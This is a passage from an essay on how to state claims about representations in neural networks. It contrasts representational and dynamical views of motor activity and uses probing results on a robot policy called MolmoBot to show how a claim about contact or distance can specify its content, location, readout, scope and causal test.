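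Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend leaving the concept somewhat vague while research continues. They quote a biologist's warning that premature definition suggests "precision where there is none". The warning also applies to stating when a claim holds. In Li and colleagues' tests, success after a switch fell gradually, so "until about step 10" describes the result better than an exact cutoff would.

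### Encoding a movement or setting it in motion

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to describe motor activity in terms of representation. On the representational view, a neuron's firing encodes some property of the movement, such as its direction, and researchers have to find out which. Eberhard Fetz criticised this search in 1992, arguing that neurons can help produce a movement without encoding any property an experimenter would recognise. The alternative is a dynamical view, which describes activity by the movement it produces, as Churchland and colleagues' starting-state account does.

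A dynamical claim involves two times, when the activity occurs and when it has its effect. For example, a researcher might claim that if the motor cortex is in state s when the movement begins, the arm will curve to the left. This can be true even if a neuron's tuning changes completely between those times, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether the neuron "still" represents the direction.

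The two views are partly compatible, because Shea allows a state to represent something it causes. One of Shea's examples is a toy vehicle with an internal component that correlates with the vehicle's velocity because it sets that velocity. By this standard, preparatory activity could represent the coming reach. Yetman's account, however, covers only states that describe how things are, so it would apply to MolmoBot's "beliefs" but not to its "commands".

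Churchland and colleagues' findings are evidence against each neuron having a fixed meaning, but the population could still carry information about the reach.

In a policy without memory, no internal state develops from one query to the next. The dynamics involve the robot and its surroundings:

zₜ₊₁ = E(zₜ, π(g(zₜ)))

where π gives the robot's action and E describes how the world responds. (This simple version assumes a new query at every step.) *Representation Biases* mentions a similar tradition in the study of intelligence, which emphasises the interaction between a system and its environment and treats representations as dynamic. Here, the closest thing to a starting state is the arrangement of the arm and the objects, which Li and colleagues changed when they relocated the arm.

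The dynamical view is another reason to follow a rollout after an edit, but we still need claims about content. To predict what the robot will do when both bowls have moved, we must know whether the network responds to the bowl itself or to its usual position. Someone monitoring the robot also needs to know which bowl it will fetch, and a description of the dynamics alone may not provide that.

### Writing the claim out

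A usable claim specifies what information is represented, where it is in the network, how it is read, in which phase or states the claim holds, and what happens when a researcher changes the information. Naming a phase is precise enough if the representation and its effects stay much the same throughout that phase. If pauses, retries or a change of speed alter the result, the claim should describe the states instead. If the policy has memory, the claim may also have to include earlier events.

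The results for contact and distance in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* show how this works for a stable code and a changing one:

| Part of the claim | Contact | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the gripper is touching the target | How far the gripper is from the target, up to 70 cm |
| Location | MolmoBot's backbone, layer 24 | MolmoBot's backbone, layer 21 |
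| Readout | One linear classifier, 91.3% accurate on ordinary runs | Two linear probes in nearly unrelated directions, with errors of about 1.3 cm at close range and 3.6 cm further away |
| Phase or states | Ordinary runs, forced early touches and forced slips | One probe below 15 cm and the other above it, tested in the first four action chunks |
| Causal test | Not yet done | Not yet done |

The contact claim doesn't need to specify a phase, because the same classifier worked on and off the usual schedule, though less accurately off it. The distance claim needs a state index, because the short-range code depends on how close the target is. It doesn't depend on the phase, so adding "during the grasp" would be misleading. The mention of the first four chunks states how far the evidence goes. Later in a run, the gripper may be holding something or blocking the camera, and the same probes might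 not work.

Without a causal test, both claims are only about what can be decoded from the network. To test whether the policy uses information about contact, a researcher could make the network represent contact while the gripper is empty, without changing the images. If the policy does use it, the robot might start to lift too soon.

If the policy treats the distance reading as a belief, raising it by 2 centimetres should make the gripper move about 2 centimetres too far. If the policy also uses the two codes in different ranges, editing the short-range code should have this effect at 10 centimetres but not at 40, and editing the long-range code should have it at 40 but not at 10. If neither edit has any effect, the 15-centimetre boundary describes where each probe works, not where the policy uses each code. For claims about an instruction, Li and colleagues' transmission ratio could serve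 as the causal test if the researcher measures it in the states that the claim covers.
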